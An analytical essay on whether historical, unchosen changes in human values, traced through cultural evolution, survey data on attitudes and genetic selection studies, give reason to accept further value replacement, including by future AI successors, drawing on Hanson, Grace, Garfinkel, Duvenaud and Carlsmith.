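# Past Changes in Human Values and Whether We Should Accept the Next Ones

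## What is the argument from past changes of values?

Human values change between generations, and over enough time descendants may keep very little of what their ancestors cared about most. Writers on ethics and on the long-term future disagree about what we should conclude from this. Some think we should accept that our own values will change as much, or that we must adapt or die out. Others hold that we may refuse a future that is not good by our present values.

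One past change in values came with the spread of farming. Before it, people lived in small bands by hunting and gathering. If recent foragers are a fair guide, many of those bands valued sharing and keeping any one man from ruling the rest. Their descendants came to live under kings, keep slaves and distinguish more sharply between ranks and between men and women. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi attributes the change to competition for land. Farming produced more food from a given area, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when their growth brought them into conflict with foragers. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. The early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, and Jared Diamond called the transition the worst mistake our species ever made. Assadi replies that it was not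 really a mistake, since nobody was in a position to decide whether it happened, though he thinks most people would have decided against farming if they had had the choice.

### Terms

People care about a *final value* for its own sake and an *instrumental value* because it serves something else. Suppose a band of foragers always shares its meat, but its descendants stop. If the foragers cared about sharing for its own sake, the group has lost a final value. If they shared only as insurance against a bad week's hunting, and their descendants stopped once they had granaries, the group's final values may not have changed. The two histories look alike from outside. Present values are hard to judge for the same reason. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for many goals, so wide agreement on them is weak evidence that people share final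 values.

*Value replacement* is a change after which an earlier generation's values no longer shape a society. It can happen without anyone changing their mind. When farmers drove foragers out of a valley, for example, the foragers' values stopped shaping life there, though each forager may have kept them until death. *Value drift* is a narrower term for value change that no one chose and that did not come from better reasoning. If a people gave up slavery because they thought about it and saw that it was wrong, that would be value replacement but not value drift.

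*Selection* happens when some inherited or copied traits, such as genes or customs, spread more than others because their carriers leave more copies. Nunn (2022), in *History as Evolution*, gives the standard definition of culture from evolutionary anthropology, which covers the knowledge, technology, values, beliefs and norms that people can pass to one another and to later generations. *Cultural evolution* is change in learned beliefs, norms and values through copying, variation and selection. Some of that selection works on whole groups, and *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* (2025) credits competition between groups with the rise of large-scale cooperation.

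David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave an extreme example of selection on culture in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation: the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that believed, in his telling, in no violence and no sex. There are no Cathars now. (The real history is messier. Celibacy bound only the sect's elite, and a crusade and an inquisition had a good deal to do with its end.)

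A trait is *adaptive* if it tends to increase the number of later copies of itself or of its carriers. Assadi writes, "Selective fitness and moral desirability are two different properties." For example, if some ancient states outgrew their neighbours because they kept slaves, then slavery was adaptive for them, but it was still wrong.

### The argument in steps

With those terms, the *argument from precedent* goes like this:

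1. The values that shaped earlier societies gave way to different values.
2. Nobody chose this.
3. We, who live with the result, find it acceptable.
4. We stand to our successors as our ancestors stood to us.
5. So we should accept the replacement of our own values.

The claim that earlier values were replaced is about the past, so historians, anthropologists and geneticists can test it. They would have to show more than a change of customs because, as with the shared meat, a practice can disappear while the final value behind it survives and is expressed in another way.

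To show that nobody chose a change, we need to know how it came about and what people would have chosen instead. Assadi offers a usable test. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He compares that direction with the one the dominant actors would have set beforehand if they could. A compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied does not count. The spread of farming passes this test fairly easily, but other changes do not. Assadi mentions political constitutions and the features of world religions, which have lasted a long time and seem to owe a lot to particular people's decisions. The campaigns against slavery also had organisers who knew what they wanted to achieve.

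This is a problem for the argument because the changes that people today most approve of may well be ones that somebody argued and fought for. If so, history contains many changes that nobody chose and many that we find acceptable, but they are different changes. A defender of the argument needs examples of changes that nobody chose and that we now find acceptable.

Whether the result is acceptable is a moral judgement, so a survey could show that people approve of how things turned out but not that they are right to. We also assess the last five centuries using values that developed during them. A European of 1500 would probably have been horrified to see women voting and gay couples living openly.

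The claim that we are to our successors what our ancestors are to us combines an analogy with a forecast. The analogy holds only if the two relations are alike in the respects that matter morally, and someone has to say which respects those are. The forecast is even harder to defend, because past changes cover only a small part of the range of values that people might come to hold. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, calls this range "axiological possibility space" and describes it as vast. Past changes therefore don't guarantee that the next values will resemble earlier ones.

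Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because it is about what we should do, and the premises are about what happened, how we feel about it and where we stand. The argument also needs a principle, roughly that if later people will find a change acceptable, earlier people have a reason to accept it. That principle needs an ethical argument, since historical evidence cannot establish it, and someone who doubts it can still accept all four premises.

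### Hanson, Grace and Garfinkel

Three writers developed most of the argument's current form, all in response to people who feared that humanity might lose control of the future, usually to machines.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, recast that fear as an old conflict between generations. His 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion", a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the dangers of artificial intelligence, begins from three long trends. Human capacity has grown. Its growth rate has risen in jumps, with the transitions from primates to humans to farming to industry. Values have changed along with capacity, faster when it grew faster, with genes carrying many of the early changes and culture most of the recent ones. Values therefore change more within a single lifetime than they used to, so older people share the world with younger, more powerful people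 whose values they dislike. Hanson thinks it makes little difference whether the successors are machines or humans. Parents have always tried to impose their values on their children, with modest success.

Hanson coined the name "value totalitarians" for those who would go further and stop unwanted value change by central control. He doubted that their programme was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would require, but he conceded that it was a possible response. He later added longer lifespans to the causes of conflict, since they make more generations overlap. With less confidence, he also added the prospect that people's values will become easier to change. He thought at that time that we lack the coordination to control value change usefully, and that even if we had it, the benefits might not outweigh the drawbacks.

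Hanson's trends support the first premise but cast some doubt on the fourth. Foragers died long before the values of settled kingdoms had displaced their own, whereas people in a fast-changing world may live to see their values displaced and suffer from it. A defender of the argument has to explain why this difference between us and our ancestors does not matter.

The researcher Katja Grace gave reasons to doubt that people today control the future, although they decide who is born and what gets built. Even if parents could give their children exactly their own values, some parents would have more children than others, so the mix of values in the population would keep shifting. New institutions could have a similar effect without changing any individual's values, by making some motives easier to act on than others. Grace concluded that if things continue as they have for the last few thousand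 years, our distant descendants' values will be as strange to us as ours would be to our distant ancestors.

That is close to the fourth premise, but Grace also noticed something that counts against it. Every past generation was genetically much like the one before, and this protected whatever is most basic in human nature. Genetic engineering could remove that protection.

Ben Garfinkel, who also supervised Assadi's research, states the argument most boldly, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum (as "bgarfinkel"). He objects to the phrase "humanity losing control of its future" because humanity has never had such control. He argues that no one decided that farming would replace foraging, that complex states would arise, that slavery and disease would become common, or that social hierarchies would become more rigid. No one really chose the modern world either, or even understood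 it as it emerged. He concludes that as long as competitive pressures stay strong, or random drift stays substantial, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". In a footnote he allows that particular people or groups, such as the early Christians, sometimes have a fairly lasting influence.

When readers questioned him, Garfinkel narrowed the claim in two ways. First, he does not think that changing values drove most of this history. People did not shift to farming because they had grown fonder of slavery or less attached to equality, in his view, and the changes in values that did occur came to a significant degree from changes in technology and the economy. He guessed that without those technological and economic changes, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. He offers this as an intuition, but if it is right, much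 of what the argument from precedent counts as replacement of values was a by-product of technological and economic change. Second, he separated two questions that the argument tends to conflate, whether the outcome will be worse and whether we will have less freedom to choose it. A future could be much worse by our values than farming was by the foragers' values, even if we had as much freedom to choose it as they had. One reader doubted the size of the change itself, and thought that the values of humans 150,000 years ago were not so very different from ours on an absolute scale.

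Garfinkel's claim depends on competition and drift remaining strong. If they weakened enough, some generation might become the first that could choose. Garfinkel himself mentions that people might achieve strong coordination and then lock certain things in. He adds that missing such a chance would be a loss only if that generation would have chosen something better than what was coming anyway. Assadi observes that for most of history the technology for a world government able to solve global coordination problems did not exist, which limits how far we can infer from an unchosen past that the future will also be unchosen. Fixing values so firmly that later generations cannot change them, or *value lock-in*, has its own dangers, and *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* advises against doing it prematurely.

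None of the three writers concludes in these works that we should accept the replacement of our values because our ancestors' values were replaced too. Hanson comes closest, but his reasons are cost and feasibility. Grace mostly wanted to predict which values would gain or lose influence. Garfinkel says outright that progress in artificial intelligence could lead to an alienating and bad future.

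### Two other claims, and a way to refuse

People often confuse the argument from precedent with the slogan "adapt or die", which means that those who do not change to fit the competition will disappear. The slogan has no premise about whether anyone finds the result acceptable. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* makes a prediction of this kind, that our descendants will mainly value reproduction, and Hanson sees no way to avoid this except to stop evolution.

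The opposing claim is that one may refuse a future one would not recognise as good. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an early and strong version in *Value is Fragile*, where he holds that a future not shaped by detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines an opponent who finds it bigoted to bind the future to human prejudices and would rather let it go its own way. To refuse such a future, one need only think that the loss would be grave and that the replacement of earlier values does not oblige anyone to consent to it.

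A person can believe the prediction and still refuse to change. A Cathar could have known that his way of life would die out and kept to it anyway. Conversely, someone who finds the argument from precedent worthless might still adapt out of prudence.

Duvenaud accepts the history but rejects the conclusion. He told 80,000 Hours that every animal has had either to evolve into something unrecognisable and "morally alien to it", or to die, and that humans are by default in the same position. He finds this alarming. He put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, at about 70 to 80 per cent. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, then asked what the figure would be if he thought a dynamic future full of intelligent beings was good even though he did not find it beautiful. Duvenaud said probably only 5 or 10 per cent, for the remaining risk that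 some lasting power would fix the wrong values in place. These are guesses made in conversation. But both answers assume the same forecast and differ only in how he values the outcome, so the forecast alone cannot settle whether to accept it.

When Wiblin asked about the moral philosophy behind his worry, Duvenaud replied that "in some sense we decide what is morally deserving", and that existing humans, or something like them, should decide what becomes of the future instead of leaving it to a race to the bottom. He agreed that this makes him an anti-realist, someone who denies that moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A moral realist could also reject a future shaped by competition, arguing that competition favors whatever gets copied and that moral truths have no obvious advantage there. Duvenaud called himself "pretty morally confused" and said he might mind such a future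 much less if he thought about it for longer.

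## How have culture and genes changed what people value?

### How people pick up values

People learn most of their values from other people, and whom they learn from affects how fast values can change. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who worked out much of the early mathematics of cultural transmission, divided this learning into three kinds, according to whether people copy their parents, their peers or other older people, such as teachers and priests. If children copied only their parents, a value could spread no faster than the families that held it grew. If those families raised four children per couple and everyone else raised two, their numbers would double relative to everyone else's about every thirty years. But people who copy their peers can take up a new value within a year and drop it the next.

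Institutions can be faster still, because one curriculum or one sermon reaches thousands of children. Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation in which Robin Hanson tells Katja Grace that this is how we get humans to share our values. Schools and other institutions press young people to act as if they already had their society's values, and eventually they do have them. Hanson also thinks that argument does little to change values, and that people mostly go along with the world around them. (The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in another of the conversations, replied that this wasn't true of him.)

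People also tend to copy what most people around them do. This keeps a village's customs stable and different from the next village's, so selection can act on the differences between groups. A custom that helps a village win wars, feed more children or attract newcomers can spread even if most of the villagers would be happier without it. The process is slow when it depends on whole groups dying out. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated in 1995, from records of group extinction in New Guinea, that a single helpful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Customs can spread faster where people imitate a successful neighbour, because no group has to die out first.

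New technology and new wealth can change values even when people don't copy each other, because they make some values easier or harder to live by. Reliable contraception made sex before marriage less risky, and pensions made it less important to have children for support in old age. Millions of people can respond to such a change separately and end up with similar values.

Garfinkel attributes most of the change since foraging to technology and economic growth, and a smaller part to random drift, meaning chance variation in what people copy. In his view, many kinds of society may appear, but the available technology influences which of them last. A reader objected that vegetarianism has for centuries been much more common in India than in southern China, though the climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that this was a good example and added the religious difference between Christian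 Europe and the Muslim Middle East, which has lasted more than a thousand years. He accepts that drift can produce large and lasting differences, but still expects technology to matter more over many thousands of years.

### Foragers, farmers and industry

Hanson theorises that the ways people make a living have shaped their values since farming began. In *Two Types of People*, a 2010 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he contrasts foragers with farmers, drawing on books about both. He describes foragers as travelling more, working fewer hours, talking openly about sex, and accepting divorce and homosexuality. They have fewer children and are reluctant to discipline them. They dislike bragging and inequality and want everyone to have a say in group decisions. Farmers, in his description, stay near where they grew up and work longer at duller jobs. They care about honour and self-control, believe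 in gods who enforce the rules, accept rank and slavery, and make better warriors. The foragers resemble modern liberals, and the farmers resemble modern conservatives.

In his account, people acted like farmers while farming required it. Industry then made them rich enough to return to forager ways, which feel more natural. Industrial values mix farmer and forager ways, because factories, offices and schools still need ranking and obedience. In Lantz's paraphrase, we are now "hyper-farmers" at work and foragers at home.

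The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Hanson says the two types match the differences between rich and poor countries in the World Values Survey. The historian Ian Morris has a related theory. His *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) contrasts today's widespread approval of democracy and gender equality with the attitudes of most people in the ten thousand years before the nineteenth century.

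In *Staying Like Foragers*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports asking three large language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to score each as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes they could classify, 37 per cent went towards forager ways in 1400–1726, 59 per cent in 1726–1826, 65 per cent in 1826–1926 and 89 per cent in the last hundred years.

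The direction fits the theory, since the West became rich only towards the end of this time. But the models picked the changes as well as scoring them, and their training data probably included a good deal about foragers and farmers, some of it by Hanson. He reports no comparison with human judges who did not know the theory. He also cites other causes of the recent trend, including education, travel, trade and the youth cultures that form in schools. Any of these might produce part of the trend without any influence from our foraging past.

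It is also doubtful that foragers had one set of values to go back to. Gowdy (2021), in *Hunter Gatherers and the Crisis of Civilization*, agrees that the way people make a living shapes their values, but he follows the anthropologist James Woodburn in distinguishing foragers who use their food at once from those who work for a later return. Some peoples on the Pacific coast of North America, who lived largely on stored fish, had hereditary nobles and slaves but did not farm, so storing food may explain some of what Hanson attributes to farming. Razib Khan, who writes about genetics, called Hanson's method relatively "thin" because it draws inferences from coarse facts about history and human nature instead of building up from detail.

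If Hanson is right, the foragers are a weaker precedent than they first appear, because the disposition towards forager values survived some ten thousand years of farming, even though farming changed how people lived and what they taught their children. Hanson now thinks that the return to those values endangers our civilisation.

### Changed minds and new generations

A society's values can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different values take their place. Sociologists call the second process *cohort replacement*, where a cohort is a group of people born at about the same time. People who change their minds can compare the old value with the new one from experience, but hardly anyone can do this under cohort replacement, because the older people never adopt the new value and the younger people never held the old one.

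The General Social Survey has questioned American adults since 1972. One question is whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) found that the share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. Nearly all of the rise came after 1990.

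The survey mostly questions different people each time, so they could not follow individuals. Instead they fitted a line that predicts the answer from the year of the survey and the respondent's year of birth. To estimate the change within cohorts, they multiplied the effect of one survey year by the number of years. To estimate cohort replacement, they multiplied the effect of one birth year by the increase in the average respondent's year of birth. These are their results, in percentage points:

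| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

(They fitted each period separately, so the rows do not add up. The two estimates for the whole period also fall slightly short of the observed rise, because the line does not fit the data perfectly.)

Before 1991, falling acceptance within cohorts roughly cancelled out the effect of more accepting younger cohorts replacing older ones. After that, acceptance rose within cohorts too, and this contributed more to the overall change than cohort replacement did. The method cannot fully separate the effect of ageing from the effects of the times or of birth year. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for education, religious attendance and other differences in the make-up of the population, their estimate of the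 effect of cohort replacement fell by 46 per cent, while their estimate of change within cohorts hardly changed.

The rise has since stopped. In the General Social Survey's counts for this item, about 62 per cent of those who chose one of the four answers in 2021 said "not wrong at all", and about 61 per cent did in 2022. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports answers to a different question, whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The share saying yes rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 62 per cent in May 2026. Among Republicans it fell by 21 points from 2022 to 2026, though some of that could come from people changing party. Cohort replacement is too slow to explain the overall fall and would probably have raised the share, so some people seem to have changed their minds back.

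Attitudes to other sexual behaviour have changed differently. Downey's *Sexual morality* uses the same survey up to 2024 and finds that the share of people who think premarital sex is always or almost always wrong fell from about 47 to about 20 per cent, mostly because of differences between cohorts. Nearly everyone thought extramarital sex was wrong at the start and still does.

### Following the same people

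To find out whether individuals change, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used three panels from the General Social Survey, conducted between 2006 and 2014. Each panel questioned the same adults three times over four years. They tested 183 items on subjects such as politics, race, gender, religion and social life.

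They compared two models. In the *active updating* model, people who change their answer tend to keep the new one. In the *settled dispositions* model, people have a fixed tendency, and their answers move around it because of passing events or errors in the survey. The models make different predictions about the third answer. If people update, the second answer should predict it better than the first answer does. If their dispositions are settled, both earlier answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey put this into one equation:

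E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, E(y₃) is the expected third answer, α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The important number is φ, the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer. A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and a φ closer to 1 is evidence of updating.

One of their examples is whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change. This item's φ was 0.62, higher than that of three-quarters of the items.

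Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating on 75 of the 183 items. On most items, less than 1 per cent of people seemed to make a lasting change over two years, and the figure was never above 5 per cent. Where they found a consistent difference by age, younger adults usually updated more, and on some items there was no sign of updating after age 30. They conclude that much cultural change comes from younger cohorts replacing older ones.

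Views on gay rights were the striking exception. Responses to all six items on the subject showed people changing their minds, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Views on legalising marijuana also moved far in the same direction during these years, but mainly through cohort replacement.

The method can miss real change. Errors in people's answers can hide it by pushing φ towards 0.5. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the constant α absorbs the movement and φ does not reflect it. Four years is also a short period. If 1 per cent of people made a lasting change every two years, and they were different people each time, a fifth of the population would have changed after forty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes and values change after major life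 transitions. Downey, in *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?*, finds that people born in each year start out more liberal than those born the year before and give more liberal answers as they age.

The survey evidence supports the claim that a society's values can be replaced within a lifetime. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone chose the change. Even if few adults changed their minds about most things, parents, teachers and campaigners were trying to influence the young throughout.

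### Did final values change?

Surveys record attitudes, and an attitude may change while the final value behind it stays the same. In the conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Grace replied to Hanson by suggesting that instrumental values change a lot but rest on core values, such as experiencing happiness, that have not changed much. For example, she enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to enjoy something else instead, but she would not want to stop caring about having food she likes.

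Hanson answered that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with us, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. He also doubted that people know which of their values are final. For example, we might want profits so that others will like us, or want to be liked so that we can make profits. Grace agreed that we often can't tell which.

Hanson then raised a harder problem for Grace. A person might not mind if a song disappeared as long as people still liked hip hop, or if hip hop disappeared as long as they still liked music, or even if music disappeared as long as they enjoyed something else complex and skilful. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. If we describe values abstractly enough, almost any history will look like continuity. Grace replied that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. That may be true, but a historian can't use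 it to work out which values survived.

Mowshowitz argued that much ancient worship was a transaction and so an instrumental value: a worshipper of Apollo who learned that it brought no practical benefit would be content to stop. Hanson replied that many attitudes to marriage, family, nation and war do not feel like means to an end to the people who hold them. Both can be right about different people, and a dead religion may have had some worshippers who valued worship for its benefits and others who valued it for its own sake.

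The survey items leave the same doubt about whether final values changed. Downey conjectures that objections based on immediate harm are more stable than objections based on social norms and religion, which would explain why disapproval of adultery lasted and disapproval of premarital sex did not. That would fit Grace's view, since concern about harm seems to be one of the core values she describes. But Downey points out that multiple-choice answers don't show what people had in mind. Someone who stopped condemning gay couples may have kept the same final values and learned that the couples did no harm, or may have lost a final value by ceasing to care about a kind of purity they had valued for its own sake.

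Grace's warning about this evidence is fair, but it does not show that final values stayed the same. To show that, she would need evidence about why people in the past held their values.

### One ancestor's DNA and a population's traits

Genes also affect what people care about, but two kinds of genetic change are easy to confuse. One is the dilution of a particular ancestor's DNA. A child gets half its DNA from each parent, so a grandchild has on average a quarter of a given grandparent's. After k generations, the expected share through a single line of descent is 1/2ᵏ. After ten generations, or about three centuries, it is 1/1,024, or less than 0.1%. Because DNA passes down in long stretches, a descendant that distant may have none of the ancestor's DNA.

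An ancestor's DNA can be diluted almost to nothing in each descendant while the average person in the population stays just as tall, as timid or as fond of children as before. If every couple has two children, an ancestor has on average 2ᵏ lines of descent after k generations, each carrying an expected 1/2ᵏ of the ancestor's DNA. The shares still add up to one person's worth of DNA, spread over more people. The rest of each descendant's DNA comes from other members of the population, who had much the same variants.

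For the average to change, some variants have to become more common than others. Migration and chance can do this, and so can selection. For selection, geneticists use the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of a trait among parents, counting each parent once per child, and its average in their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from the added-up effects of genes. The response, R, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

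Suppose h² is 0.3 and S is 0.1 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) Then R is 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, the average moves by one standard deviation in about 33 generations, or nearly a thousand years. The average person would then score higher than about 84 per cent of the original population.

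This holds only if both numbers stay constant, and they rarely do for so long. Heritability depends on the environment as well as on genes, and fertility patterns can reverse within decades. The equation can also give the wrong answer when something else causes both the trait and the number of children. If city life made people more tolerant and led them to have smaller families, tolerant people would have fewer children, but any genes for tolerance need not become rarer.

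### What the genetic studies measured

*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) measured selection in a modern population of 109,120 Icelanders. It used a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants, to predict how much education people get. People with higher scores had children later and had fewer of them. The effect was stronger for women, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the education people had received, so time in school does not fully explain it.

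In a sample of 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or about 0.03 per generation. The worked example has the same figure, but measured in standard deviations of education rather than of the score. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast.

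Icelanders nevertheless got more education over this period, despite the selection. Kari Stefansson, who co-wrote the study, said in a statement reported by ZME Science that this was because people control the education system in which the genes have their effects. The study also covers only one small country over eighty years, too short a time to show that the genetic trend will last.

Ancient DNA covers a much longer period. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for genetic variants that became steadily more common because they helped their carriers, and tried to separate them from those that spread through migration. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, they combined new data from 10,016 ancient people with 5,820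 published ancient sequences and 6,438 modern ones.

In a 2024 preprint of the study, which used a smaller sample, the genetic score that predicts body fat today fell by about one standard deviation over ten thousand years. That is roughly 0.003 standard deviations per generation, a tenth of the rate in the worked example. Variants now associated with more schooling became more common over the same period but rarer in twentieth-century Iceland, so selection on the same kind of variant can change direction. According to the preprint, these traits were measured in modern industrial societies, and it is unclear what the variants did for people who had no schools.

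Neither study measured values. Robert Rowthorn's *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011) comes closer, but it presents a model, not observations. Rowthorn assumed that religious people have more children because of their culture, and that a gene makes its carriers more likely to become or remain religious. The gene has no direct effect on fertility, but it spreads because its carriers more often belong to the group with larger families.

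To illustrate the cultural half of this with invented numbers, suppose religious couples have three children, secular couples have two, everyone marries within their own group and nobody switches groups. A religious minority of 10 per cent becomes a majority in six generations. If a fifth of religious children leave in each generation, the religious share levels off at 40 per cent. Rowthorn found that such defections also slow the gene's spread but do not stop it, because people who leave carry copies of the gene into the secular population. The gene eventually predominates as long as religious people keep having more children and mostly marry each other.

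Those conditions are demanding: fertility differences would have to last for many generations, and no one has found a single gene that works as the model assumes. Twin studies do suggest that genes influence religious and political attitudes, so selection on them is possible. But even if people inherit a tendency towards religion, culture mostly determines which god they worship and what that god demands.

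### Which precedent is stronger?

The survey and the Icelandic study can be roughly compared in standard deviations. Suppose that attitudes to same-sex relations follow a bell curve, and that people answer "not wrong at all" if they are above some fixed point on it. A rise from 11.8 to 58.3 per cent then means the average moved about 1.4 standard deviations in 45 years. Over the same period, the Icelandic score would have fallen by 0.045 standard deviations. By this rough comparison, cultural change was about thirty times as fast as genetic change. But attitudes to same-sex relations changed unusually quickly. The same calculation gives about 0.8 standard deviations in 52 years for premarital sex, and almost no change for extramarital sex.

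Cultural change is also easier to reverse, as the recent Gallup figures show. Hanson's theory describes a reversal after thousands of years. Genetic change is slower, but schools and laws cannot undo it in a generation.

In recorded history, culture is a much stronger precedent than genes for changes in what people value. It has clearly replaced norms about sex, rank and religion, though it is less clear how often it has replaced final values. The genetic studies show that selection continues, but not that it has changed any final value in this period. Genes are a better precedent over millions of years, during which they helped turn the ancestors we share with chimpanzees into people who care about justice and music. As far as anyone knows, those ancestors could not consider what their descendants would value, so they could not accept the change or object to it.

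## Does our approval of past changes give us reason to accept further ones?

Most people today are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix their values permanently, since the Greeks kept slaves and excluded women from politics. It seems to follow that we should not fix our values either, because later people will be glad we didn't. Hanson relies on similar reasoning. As Lantz paraphrases him, he told Mowshowitz that we are here because our ancestors did not know how strange the future would get and did not coordinate to prevent it.

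Anyone who argues this way is using what we can call the *gladness test*: a change in values was acceptable if the people it produced are glad it happened.

### The gladness test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that people would approve of almost any change that gave them their values, because they would usually be glad that it had not produced people with different values instead. He imagines that by some horrible mistake we set in motion a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. They would be glad that we had not controlled the values of the future more, because then there would have been less suffering, but their gladness gives us no reason to bring them about.

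We should expect people who inherit a change in values to be glad of it whether it was good or terrible, so their gladness is only weak evidence that it was good. Suppose that the heirs of a good change are glad 99 times in 100, and the heirs of a terrible one 95 times in 100. Someone who first thought a change equally likely to be good or terrible should raise the probability that it was good from 50 to only 51 per cent after learning that its heirs were glad. Regret would be far more informative, because the probability should fall to about 17 per cent if the heirs were sorry.

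If the Greeks had managed to keep their descendants' values Greek, those descendants would now be glad of it, just as we are glad that values changed. They could then cite their own approval as a reason for every generation to control the values of the next.

Carlsmith notes that people are often glad that history went exactly as it did, because even a slightly different history would have contained different people. (Philosophers call the puzzles this raises the *non-identity problem*.) This part of our gladness about the past is not about values. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be glad to be alive without thinking that the war was good.

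We have reasons to approve of the end of slavery, such as what slavery did to the slaves, and do not merely feel glad that it ended. Those reasons support our approval of that change, but they do not support accepting whatever comes next. If slavery was wrong because of what it did to slaves, we have the same reason to oppose any future change that would bring it back.

### A moral optical illusion

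In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud offers a different explanation of why the inference is tempting, calling it "kind of a moral optical illusion". The common argument he describes is that letting people a thousand years ago lock in their values would have been a huge mistake from our point of view, so by induction, letting us lock in ours would be a huge mistake from the point of view of future beings. If we measure progress by how close an era's values are to our own, the past looks worse the further back we go, and the line rises to the present. After that it falls, because values move away from ours again and look steadily more alien and wrong.

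Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Put a society's values on a single line and let them move 10 points every century, from 0 in the year 1500 to 50 in 2000, which stands for today. Then score each century with

score = 100 − |v − s|

where v is the position of that century's values, s is the position of the standard, and the bars mean the distance between the two in either direction.

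| Year | Position of values | Score by today's values (s = 50) | Score by the values of 1500 (s = 0) | Score by a moral truth at 80 (s = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| 1600 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 1700 | 20 | 70 | 80 | 40 |
| 1800 | 30 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| 1900 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 2000 (today) | 50 | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| 2100 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 80 |
| 2200 | 70 | 80 | 30 | 90 |
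| 2300 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| 2400 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 90 |
| 2500 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 80 |

Someone today who scores each century by how close its values are to ours gets 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The next century cannot continue the pattern by scoring 110, because nothing can be closer to our values than they are themselves. Someone from 1500 would see the same history as one long decline, and people in 2200 would see a rise that continued through our time and ended with their own. The values moved at the same speed and in the same direction throughout.

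A moral realist will say that nobody's current values are the right standard. Suppose the moral truth is at 80, and scores keep rising after today until they reach 100 in 2300. A generation that fixed its values in 2000 would have stayed at 70 for good.

Even so, the realist's scores in the table peak in 2300 and then fall, because values drift past the truth without anyone noticing. The scores would stay at 100 only if people could recognise the truth when they reached it, and we cannot tell from the trend alone whether they would. The truth could also lie behind us. If it were at 20, values would have been best in the century that began in 1700 and would have been getting worse ever since, even though they seemed to improve by our own standard. The scores by today's values are the same in all these cases, so we cannot use them to work out which case we are in.

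Wiblin made the realist's point to Duvenaud with an analogy. If people had locked in their views on natural science in 1000 AD, they would have gone on making errors ever since. Duvenaud agreed, but thought this made no difference to what we should do. He expects that, by default, our successors will care about growth and not about morality, so if we happen to care about the true morality today, we need to preserve it. This is a good answer to someone who would let competition decide, but a weaker one to someone who wants to keep thinking about ethics and is afraid of preserving a mistake.

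The analogy between ethics and astronomy is also imperfect. An astronomer in 1000 AD wanted to predict eclipses, and we could show him that our methods predict them better, so he would have to prefer our astronomy by his own standards. It is much less clear that we could show people of his time that our ethics is better by their own standards.

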